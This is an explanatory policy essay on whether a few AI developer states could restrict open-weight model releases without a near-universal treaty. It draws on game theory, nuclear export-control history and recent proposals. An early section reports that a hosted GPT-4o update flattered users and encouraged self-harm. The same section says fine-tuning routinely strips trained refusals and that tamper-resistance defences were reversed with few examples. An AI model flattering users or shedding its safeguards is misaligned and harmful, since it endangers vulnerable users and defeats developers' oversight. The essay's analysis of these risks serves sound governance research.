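# Restricting the release of AI models in a few developer states instead of seeking a universal agreement

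## What open-weight release is and why controlling it might need fewer states

An open-weight release is the publication of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as files that anyone can download. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run and alter the model in any country without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall the files. Releasing most models this way does little harm and considerable good, but the most capable ones can help with cyberattacks and may help with biological weapons. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict some open models.

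Few countries have a developer able to train a near-frontier model, meaning one at most about a year behind the most capable models anywhere. One proposal is for those countries alone to forbid the publication of dangerous weights or require a permit for it. This might contain the spread of dangerous capabilities without a treaty that nearly every state would have to join. Some critics think that participation has to be much broader, and others think that governments should leave open release alone.

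### Weights and hosted access

Training a large model means feeding it large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the research, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model is a set of files, which can be copied at almost no cost.

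Most people who use AI have hosted access: the developer keeps the files containing the model's weights, and the user sends requests and gets answers through a website, an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Those customers still work through the developer's interface. With an open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, users get the files themselves.

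People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers withhold the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This distinction matters less for control than it does to programmers, because the weights are what someone needs to run or repurpose a model.

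People have good reasons to want open-weight models. A firm can use one while keeping sensitive data on its own machines, a university can study it without asking permission, and a group with little money can adapt it to a language that no large company serves well.

### Why nobody can undo a release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since been downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version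 and hoped that people switched.

A government can also force a developer to withdraw a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. They stayed down worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which is critical of the order. A single directive to a single company had made both models unavailable worldwide, which no directive could have done to gpt-oss-120b because its weights were already public.

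Hosting sites can delist a published model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

Open-weight release also makes safeguards easier to remove. Developers of hosted models use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, but people who run a model on their own computers can leave the filters out. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove, because fine-tuning on examples of the unwanted behaviour can undo them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have been working on weights that resist such tampering, but a late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that other researchers have reversed those defences with fewer than 100 training examples.

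The more promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less. Several teams have used filtering to reduce models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but it was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

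The developer also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. A company that offers hosted access can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that once the weights are out, no central source of data shows who is running them or for what. Researchers rely instead on download counts and the number of modified versions that people upload. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Chinese open models, found that in every size class the best community-modified versions matched or surpassed the official release. A safety test on the day of publication can therefore understate what later versions built from the same weights will be able to do.

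The two camps agree on most of this but disagree about what to do in response. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement in favour of open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control.

### One model from training to use abroad

Suppose a company in country A trains a model called Heron. The closest real case is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

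While Heron is in training, country A has authority over the company and can demand tests and reports and forbid publication in advance. Other states may have indirect influence through the hardware. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set new licensing rules for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. If Heron's developer trains on rented American chips in a third country, the US government has some influence over whether the training happens.

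For its first eleven days, Heron is available only through the company's website. People worldwide use it, but every request goes to machines the company controls, and country A can order the company to stop, much as the US government did with Anthropic.

Then the company uploads the weights to a sharing site in country B. Until the upload, country A can prevent the release with an order. *Policy Approaches*, by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, lists as one option having a government body review and approve a model's licence before the weights are released. After the upload, country B can order the site to remove the files, but country A can do little except rely on the licence terms, which the company would have to enforce in foreign courts. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

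AI models are often developed in one country and hosted in another, and blocking a hosting site at home does not keep a country's models off it. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41 per cent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in 2026.

A customer now wants to run Heron and rents computers in country C. Country C has authority over the cloud company and can tell it to refuse the customer. How well this works depends on the size of the model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that some open models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device. If the model is small enough, the customer can run it without a cloud company, so country C has no company to instruct.

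The government of country D, where the customer lives, can punish crimes committed with Heron and regulate businesses that build on it. But private use is hard to detect, and many laws do not cover it. China's rules on generative AI, for example, apply to providers that serve the public but not to research or internal use, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release.

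Controls can still have some effect at the later stages. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that an American ban on a dangerous model could bind both Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, and would push the model onto the kind of illicit sites that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary firms avoid. He sees the main difficulty as facilities, companies and customers abroad that US law cannot easily reach. That seems right, and it is why the number of countries involved matters much more after publication than before.

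### How many states each kind of rule needs

A rule on use has to bind the country where a model is used, which could be any country. Every state with users has to adopt and enforce the rule, because a state that does not may become a safe haven, where the restricted activity continues undisturbed. This is the usual argument for a universal agreement. Demand for open weights is widespread. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, which lists 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 23 start wholly or partly from existing open weights. Private users must be spread far more widely.

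A rule on publication has to bind only country A and any other country whose developers could publish something comparable. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues listed the 25 open-weight models that scored highest on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Chinese developers made 23 of them, and a French company and an American company made one each. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models by then, but one government has authority over them all. The number of states that a rule must bind can therefore stay small while the number of developers grows.

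The ranking is a year old and covers only developers that chose to publish their model weights. It largely leaves out American companies that have stronger hosted models and could publish them, and a release restriction would have to cover those companies too. The number of states involved also depends on which models the rule covers. Restricting models within a few months of the frontier would involve fewer states than restricting all models within two years of it, and a fixed threshold would involve more states as training gets cheaper.

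Having fewer members also makes each one matter more. If one state in a hundred fails to enforce a rule on use, harm from its territory continues but the others still benefit, whereas if one of three developer states releases a comparable model, people everywhere can get it, including in the two states that held back. The restriction therefore has to cover more than the United States. A 2026 essay in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would merely redirect the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. MacCarthy likewise looks to cooperation with China in particular.

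Whether China would join is uncertain. Webster (2026) judges in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends leaving release restrictions out of talks until the two governments have rebuilt some trust. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders easily.

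### Other routes, and two versions of the claim

Keeping Heron's weights unpublished closes one route by which its abilities could spread. Four others remain:

- A developer in a country outside the arrangement publishes a model about as capable as Heron.
- A company or government elsewhere trains its own model to the same level, for its own use or for its customers, and never publishes it.
- A thief steals Heron's weights, or an insider leaks them.
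- Someone with hosted access to Heron trains another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and the new model acquires some of Heron's abilities.

The effect of a release restriction depends on how quickly these routes provide access and who gets it. A spy agency that steals a model's weights may keep them to itself, whereas anyone can download weights that a foreign developer releases openly.

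The weak form of the proposal is that if the developer states restrict publication, most people elsewhere will get a dangerous capability later than they otherwise would. This only requires the remaining routes to the capability to be slower than publication or open to fewer people. To be useful, the delay must also be long enough for someone to act, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. Open models lag behind hosted ones even without a binding restriction, and Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that puts the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The weak form therefore depends on how much delay a restriction would add to the existing lag.

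The strong version of the claim is that a few states can keep a capability from those they want to deny it to by restricting publication, without commitments from any other state. This requires all four routes to stay closed, or close enough to closed that the difference doesn't matter in practice, for as long as the capability remains dangerous.

Arguments about the proposal often shift between its strong and weak forms. If a well-funded intelligence service stole a model, that would refute the strong form for that model but not the weak form, since most criminals would still have to wait for access. A measured delay of a year would support only the weak form. MacCarthy's case for driving banned models underground belongs with the weak form, because it allows that a determined buyer might still find them. The hope that a few states could hold a capability back until defenders are ready also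 belongs there, even though it sounds like a claim of sufficiency, because it assumes that the capability will eventually spread.

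## The case for controlling release in a few developer states

The best argument for the weak form of the proposal has five premises:

1. Very few states have a developer able to train a near-frontier model. These are the developer states.
2. Their governments have legal authority over those developers.
3. Publishing a model's weights is a single event, and a regulator can test the model before it happens.
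4. A few governments can reach a deal, and catch and punish cheating, more easily than nearly two hundred can.
5. A delay is worth having even if the capability spreads in the end.

If all five premises hold, the developer states should agree among themselves to restrict release without waiting for a universal agreement. Each premise is plausible on its own, but the arrangement needs every developer state to take part, which is a more demanding condition than the phrase "a few states" suggests.

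### Few developers, and one moment to check them

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that international governance of the most capable models could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because only they can afford to train such models. He expected the costs to exclude start-ups, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, developed Kimi K3 despite them, so the list of companies is probably longer than he supposed. Adding another Chinese company, however, does not increase the number of governments that would need to take part.

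The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, has published rough estimates of the delay this concentration makes possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused training, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next developer would likely need a couple of years. Halting training is a much bigger step than withholding weights, and the figures reflect the state of competition in 2025. Still, adding China roughly quadruples the delay, which strongly supports starting with those two countries.

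Belfield also describes how a government could use its authority over developers. Companies would notify a regulator before a large training run and explain how they protect the weights from theft. They would then share their safety test results, and independent evaluators would run further tests. Eventually, a regulator would also decide whether the model could be released, a stage he calls "release gate regulation". A regulator unconvinced by the tests could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The gate would cover hosted models too, but it matters most for open ones, because a regulator who wrongly approves a hosted model can still order the company to withdraw it. Özcan and colleagues propose a version for open models, with tiers of openness that depend on how much safety the developer has demonstrated.

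Some companies already routinely test models before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. Two open models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well.

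That result shows that a regulator could have learned something important in advance but might have been able to do little with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common way of judging a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. On this measure of biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b added little, because Chinese companies had already published comparable models. A regulator who applies the marginal-risk test faithfully will approve any model that developers in another country have already matched, however dangerous it is.

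### What the delay is for

The case for a temporary restriction is clearest in cybersecurity. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to harden all critical computer systems, but they expect a period in which AI can attack those systems before they are fixed. If developers withhold weights during that period, fewer attackers will have the tools. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 reflects similar thinking. It set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before deployment and directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

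Biological weapons are harder to defend against, and Scher and colleagues suspect that defence may be infeasible. If so, a year's delay would provide a year without the attack but little else. That is still worth something, but the world would be no better prepared at the end of the year unless somebody had used the time to work on vaccines, surveillance or screening of DNA orders.

A temporary restriction can be good policy so long as governments do not mistake it for a permanent one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this point about limits on exports of computing power. It argues that these limits have gained time but are "structurally transient", since better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous capability requires. The same process would weaken a release restriction by enabling more developers to train the kinds of models that the first few are withholding.

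### Why one release is enough

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Clean air is an example. Since people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to let others pay. States have the same incentive, and there is no world government to collect the money from them.

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) distinguishes three kinds of global public goods by whose effort they depend on. Anomaly (2009) goes through the examples in a *Book Review* of the book. Asteroid defence is a "single best effort", because one country could build a system to deflect an asteroid and protect everybody. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many countries, though a country as small as Monaco could stay out with no noticeable effect. Eradicating polio takes every country, since the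 virus can return from any place where it survives. Barrett calls eradication a "weakest link" good, because the result depends on whoever contributes least.

Keeping a capability out of general circulation is also a weakest-link good, since a release by any one developer state undoes the restraint of the rest. Publication needs only one willing developer, which makes it a single-best-effort good and is a large part of its appeal to people who think the world benefits from open models.

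A small group of states would normally struggle to secure a weakest-link good. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett doubted that a treaty was even the right instrument for disease eradication, because eradication requires universal participation. The first premise of the argument for a few developer states avoids this problem. Any country can harbour polio, but only countries with a capable developer can publish a near-frontier model of their own, so only they can be weak links for publication. Countries without one could still be weak links in other ways, for instance by sheltering people who steal models.

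The number of links matters a great deal. Suppose that each developer state has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year without a dangerous release, and that what happens in one state has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them get through is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each state:

| Developer states | All hold for one year | All hold for three years | One-year range if outcomes are linked |
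|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.80–0.95 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.60–0.95 |

The 95 per cent figure is only an illustration, but similar figures would give much the same pattern. An arrangement between two fairly reliable states is fairly reliable, but with eight equally reliable states, it is more likely than not that at least one will let a model out within three years.

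The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the last column shows how much it could matter. At the top of the range, the states all fail in the same years, which leaves more years with no failure. Something like this might happen if a cheaper training method made publication tempting everywhere in the same year. At the bottom of the range, no two states fail in the same year, so more years include a failure. The 95 per cent figure may also be too high for a state whose rivals are all holding back, because a developer that published there would have the world's demand for open models to itself.

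More importantly, each state's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose successful containment is worth 10 to a government, and letting its developers publish is worth 8 whatever others do. Containment is worth nothing if someone else publishes first. With one partner that is 95 per cent reliable, holding back has an expected value of 9.5, so the government holds back. With seven such partners, the expected value falls to about 7, so it does better to publish. Its interests are the same in both cases, but it depends on more partners. Each of the seven can do the same calculation, which will make all of them less than 95 per cent reliable.

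If one capable state stays outside the restriction and is certain to allow publication, containment will fail however well the others behave, and each of them may as well publish too. Every capable state therefore has to join or be under enough pressure to comply anyway. A restriction that covers seven of eight developer states may provide only a little delay, and only if the eighth state's developers are some way behind.

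In this example, a government that values containment at 10 and publication at 8 has no reason to cheat if it trusts its partners, because releasing its own model would end the containment it values more. That is a better starting point than climate change, where a country can keep polluting while it benefits from other countries' cuts. But if the government values publication at 12, trust does not help, and the others will have to pay or threaten it to prevent a release. How China's leaders weigh containment against publication is therefore critical.

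### Bargaining and punishment in a small group

In a 2006 paper, Barrett explains why threats are easier to use in small groups. A threat works if it is severe enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and credible enough that the others would carry it out. His example is an agreement between the United States and Canada to clean up the Great Lakes. Each would like the other to do the cleaning, but each is better off when both clean than when neither does. Both can see that if one stops, the other will stop too, because cleaning alone is not worthwhile. In a large group, punishing one cheat by abandoning the common effort hurts too many of the remaining members. For example, when the United States declined to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without it.

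This applies only partly to model release. The threat "If you publish, so will we" is credible, because after the first release there is nothing left to protect. But it is not severe, because a second open model adds little harm to the first. Two countries that stop cleaning the Great Lakes during a dispute can resume later, whereas developer states cannot contain a model again once it is released. They need a different kind of penalty, and they need to have it ready before anyone cheats.

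According to Anomaly, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. The sanctions hurt more as membership grew. He adds that the chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, which made the treaty much less burdensome to join than Kyoto. Hosted access is a cheap substitute for open weights for many users, but a poor one for a hospital that cannot send patients' records to a foreign company.

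The main advantage of a release restriction is that violations are easy to detect. Verifying a limit on training requires inspectors in data centres, but the other members can see when a developer publishes its model openly. The remaining risk is that a government that wanted the weights released could arrange a leak and blame thieves, and its partners might never be sure whether the leak was deliberate.

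### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The main precedent for a supplier club, a small group of states that limit exports of something only they can provide, is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year the group's seven founding members began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

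In 1978 they published common guidelines with a list of goods, including nuclear material, reactors, and equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. A buyer of anything on the list had to accept international inspections. Because the guidelines were not a treaty, France could take part even though it refused at that time to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). An advantage of clubs is that they can include an important state that will not sign the universal agreement.

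Much nuclear technology still got past the group's controls. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms, including components that were not yet on any control list, and went on to build nuclear weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq also bought industrial equipment abroad for a secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 the group added a second list for dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial items that also have nuclear uses. Belfield reports that each item on this list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, which gives some idea of how many sellers the members have to watch.

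Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to export controls, because the suppliers also took many other measures. According to Bell and colleagues (2023), American governments, for example, coerced or persuaded allies such as West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes, imposed sanctions, used their influence over other countries' civilian nuclear energy, and worked with the Soviet Union to build the wider non-proliferation regime.

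That last item is the most encouraging for anyone hoping that the United States and China could restrict open models together. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers behaved somewhat like a cartel. After early proliferation disrupted both superpowers' alliances, they colluded in negotiating the NPT and in enforcing it against states that stayed out or broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted to such states, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. A summary in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) says the superpowers acted jointly to share the burden of enforcement and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint. The second reason applies almost unchanged to open models, because an American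 restriction that China did not match would give the market to Chinese developers.

In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objected that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He argues that the superpowers cooperated because they had reached rough military parity and wanted a stable Europe, and because Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Nonproliferation gave way when it clashed with larger strategic aims. Hal Brands, another contributor, gives the example of Pakistan. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to the country's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". If Nuti is right, a shared interest in stopping the spread of a technology may not be enough to hold two rivals to a restriction, and they will keep to it only while their wider relationship gives them reason to.

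Another part of Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the small-group argument less well. They hold that the superpowers were able to coerce a few states only because most of the others complied voluntarily under a "grand bargain", the NPT, which now has 191 parties. The nuclear case is therefore evidence that a small group of enforcers can work within a near-universal agreement, but much weaker evidence that the group could have managed without one.

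The analogy also fails because model weights, unlike centrifuge parts, are easy to copy. A shipment of centrifuge parts goes to one buyer, who still needs uranium, a plant and years of work. Each new buyer needs another shipment, which suppliers have another chance to stop, so they could fail in Pakistan and still slow down everyone else. A single upload of a model's weights serves every buyer at once. If a release restriction failed as often as nuclear export controls have, it would fail completely for the models concerned. Khan's stolen designs are the closest nuclear parallel, since drawings are also easy to copy, but someone who has the drawings still has to enrich uranium. Someone who has a model's weights and enough rented computers has the working system.

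The two kinds of supplier also differ in how they can monitor customers. Nuclear suppliers could sell a reactor on condition that inspectors visited it, but AI developers cannot inspect how customers use a model they have downloaded. The equivalent of a conditional sale is hosted access, which lets the developer keep watching the customer. A release restriction would in effect push buyers of the most dangerous models towards hosted access.

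### The nearest published proposals

Loke and Casper's June 2026 article in The Wire China comes closest to proposing a small group specifically for open weights. They want the United States and China to begin with a technical working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. This first step would not require a treaty, and they do not ask for a ban on release. If the group succeeded, it could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps later to "red lines" covering both open and closed models.

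They think that open models are an unusually good subject for agreement between two governments that distrust each other, because anyone can download the weights and check whether a model meets the standard. A closed model would require either trust or special arrangements for access. This is a good argument for shared standards but a weaker one for restricting release, because once a foreign researcher can download the weights and find that they break the rules, everybody else can download them too. To check a model before release, one country's evaluators must either get access to the other's unreleased models or accept the other's test results, and both require trust. After release, each government can inspect the other's models to learn whether its earlier approvals were honest.

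Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would bind outsiders by limiting their access to computer chips. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless an international agency had found that it was following agreed safeguards, which could include release gates. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, and the important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement "only needs the active participation of a small group". Chips are much more like centrifuges than model weights are, because they are physical and expensive. They also go out of date quickly, so buyers have to keep buying new ones.

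The weakness of this approach is that China, which produces most of the leading open models, may not take part. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and the chip club certainly would at first. Such a club could slow Chinese developers' training but could not forbid them to publish the models they manage to train. Belfield answers that the chip controls already exist and that his scheme would at least offer China a way to earn looser ones. He concedes that the controls also encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and home-grown chips, though in 2024 he judged that home-grown chips were years if not decades away. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that a coalition of democracies could instead admit foreign AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. That might influence a company that wants to sell hosted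 access, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an executive council in which each has a veto. Members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a little less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members would face a presumption of denial. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The agreement limits training and chips but has no separate rule on publishing weights. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using open models trained before the agreement, and they propose only to prohibit further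 training of such models above 10^23 FLOP.

Their coalition has the two leading states at the top and aims to cover the world. They reject the idea that these two could succeed by restraining only themselves: "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." They expect the two to draw in nearly everyone else through influence, security guarantees and access to chips, and to suppress dangerous development by anyone who refuses.

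Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a training limit should end if the members of NATO sign it with China while some weaker developer states stay out. He recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because that is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members would want time to react if an outsider began building one. A release restriction among a few states would need a similar provision for when an outsider's developers are about to match the models that members are withholding.

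No one appears to have defended in print the strong form of the claim, that a few states could keep a capability contained with no commitments from anyone else. Belfield comes closest with his small group of chip producers, but he also asks every importing state to accept safeguards. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list how international a halt would have to be, and how soon, as open research questions.

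## The case for seeking near-universal participation

Most people who want nearly every state to take part in governing AI start from the observation that its harms cross borders. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues in its textbook that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so even if the United States regulated strictly, developers under laxer governments could still build systems that endanger everyone. Others care more about who gets to decide. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports a warning from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that the longer AI develops without common rules, the less influence governments and citizens will have over the results. The co-chairs of a UN meeting in July 2026 concluded that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", according to UN Innovation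 Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Taken literally, that supports an agreement among several states, not all of them. Supporters of near-universal participation in a restriction on open weights have to show that a country with no near-frontier developer could undo the restriction, or should have a say in it for some other reason.

### Developers could move

A developer that cannot publish a model at home might move to a country with looser rules. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, invited technology firms to his country, promising to keep AI "unregulated" and to create a legal form for companies run entirely by AI agents or robots, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). The new legal form was still a bill in late September, and ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad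 artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who called it a leap into the void. Companies can also help to create such places. *AI regulation*, a study of how firms and regulators respond to each other, describes companies sharing the gains from moving with the places that receive them, which gives those places a reason to regulate lightly.

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to countries with minimal oversight. Developers have an interest in making this threat sound serious, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites the warning, is sceptical of it.

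*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the Californian AI safety group Redwood Research, gives good reasons to doubt that a leading American company could move abroad. The president can change export controls without asking Congress, and moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them. Another law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A leading developer would have to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers move at a time. Without those chips and American banks and investors, it would soon fall behind the rivals that stayed.

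A host country also could not easily replace the computing power the company left behind. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, compares the roughly one million chips that a single Amazon project was bringing online for Anthropic with about 57,000 in all of Europe's public supercomputers. Milei is offering a friendly legal code, but a developer that moved would be short of chips.

China has already intervened in the sale of an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, relocated from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for a reported $2 billion. Gordon (2026) reports in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to unwind it. The regulators had also reportedly barred the two founders from leaving China.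 Singapore did not resist, and its government said that the intervention broke no local law, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

However, by the time of the order, Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and its investors had reportedly been paid. Gordon also suggests that Chinese founders may now set up overseas from the start, which would give Beijing less control over them. Redwood's argument also assumes that the company wants to stay competitive. A company that only wanted to publish one finished model would need the files and somebody willing to risk prison, but no chips, and this would be closer to a leak than a relocation. The departure of whole companies therefore seems a weak reason to seek universal participation. A gradual drift of people and new firms is a better reason, though it would take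 years and the developer states could watch it happen.

### Foreign websites could host the weights

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's NTIA considered what would happen if one state prohibited open weights and others did not. Developers usually publish weights online, so the restricting state would have to stop its residents from reaching models on foreign websites. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warns that this could divide the internet into national silos, a "splinter-net". Blocking access would also give the state little protection, because a criminal in another country could still download the model and use it to attack computers in the restricting state.

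This is a serious problem for a country acting alone, but less so for an arrangement that includes every developer state. Websites in countries outside the arrangement cannot host a model that nobody has published, however many such countries there are. NTIA's notes quote a comment from RAND, an American research institute, that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors "could re-create equally capable models". Far fewer countries could do this than could host a published model.

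The number of hosting countries starts to matter once somebody leaks a model or breaks the agreement. The developer states would then want as many governments as possible to help take down copies. They could seek that help through a separate, much less demanding agreement that requires countries to remove leaked weights but doesn't limit their own developers.

### Outsiders could become developers

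As training gets cheaper, a state with no capable developer today may have one in a few years. If the developer states left that state out of their agreement, it will have made no commitment to them to restrict the release of its models.

Restricting releases might lead more states to build their own advanced models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that states unable to build leading models can either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers could copy their data, raise prices or cut them off, or avoid those systems and fall behind economically and militarily. Open models partly solve this problem, but Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading states to press for an end to releases as the models become more dangerous. They conclude that other countries should build their own. To the extent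 that governments take this advice, restricting releases will increase the number of states that must cooperate for the restriction to work.

A non-member that caught up could also cause the agreement to break up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may in some cases leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a likely example for an AI treaty is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

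It seems worth asking states to promise not to release advanced models before they have any, because a government that has just spent billions on a model will want far more in return for keeping it private than a government that has none. Supporters of a small-group agreement would instead invite each state when it is close to having such a model, since until then it has nothing to publish and its promise would add nothing to containment. They can also argue that there may be few newcomers to invite. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and doubt that any mid-sized economy could keep up alone. But staying within a year of the leaders costs less than leading, so more states may manage that. Early promises are easy to break, but it is easier to object when a state breaks its word than when it has never given it.

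### The club would be deciding for everyone else

Fudan University cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, praised the new UN dialogue as one "where every government has a seat at the table", in remarks published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A supplier club would include only countries that already have the technology it restricts.

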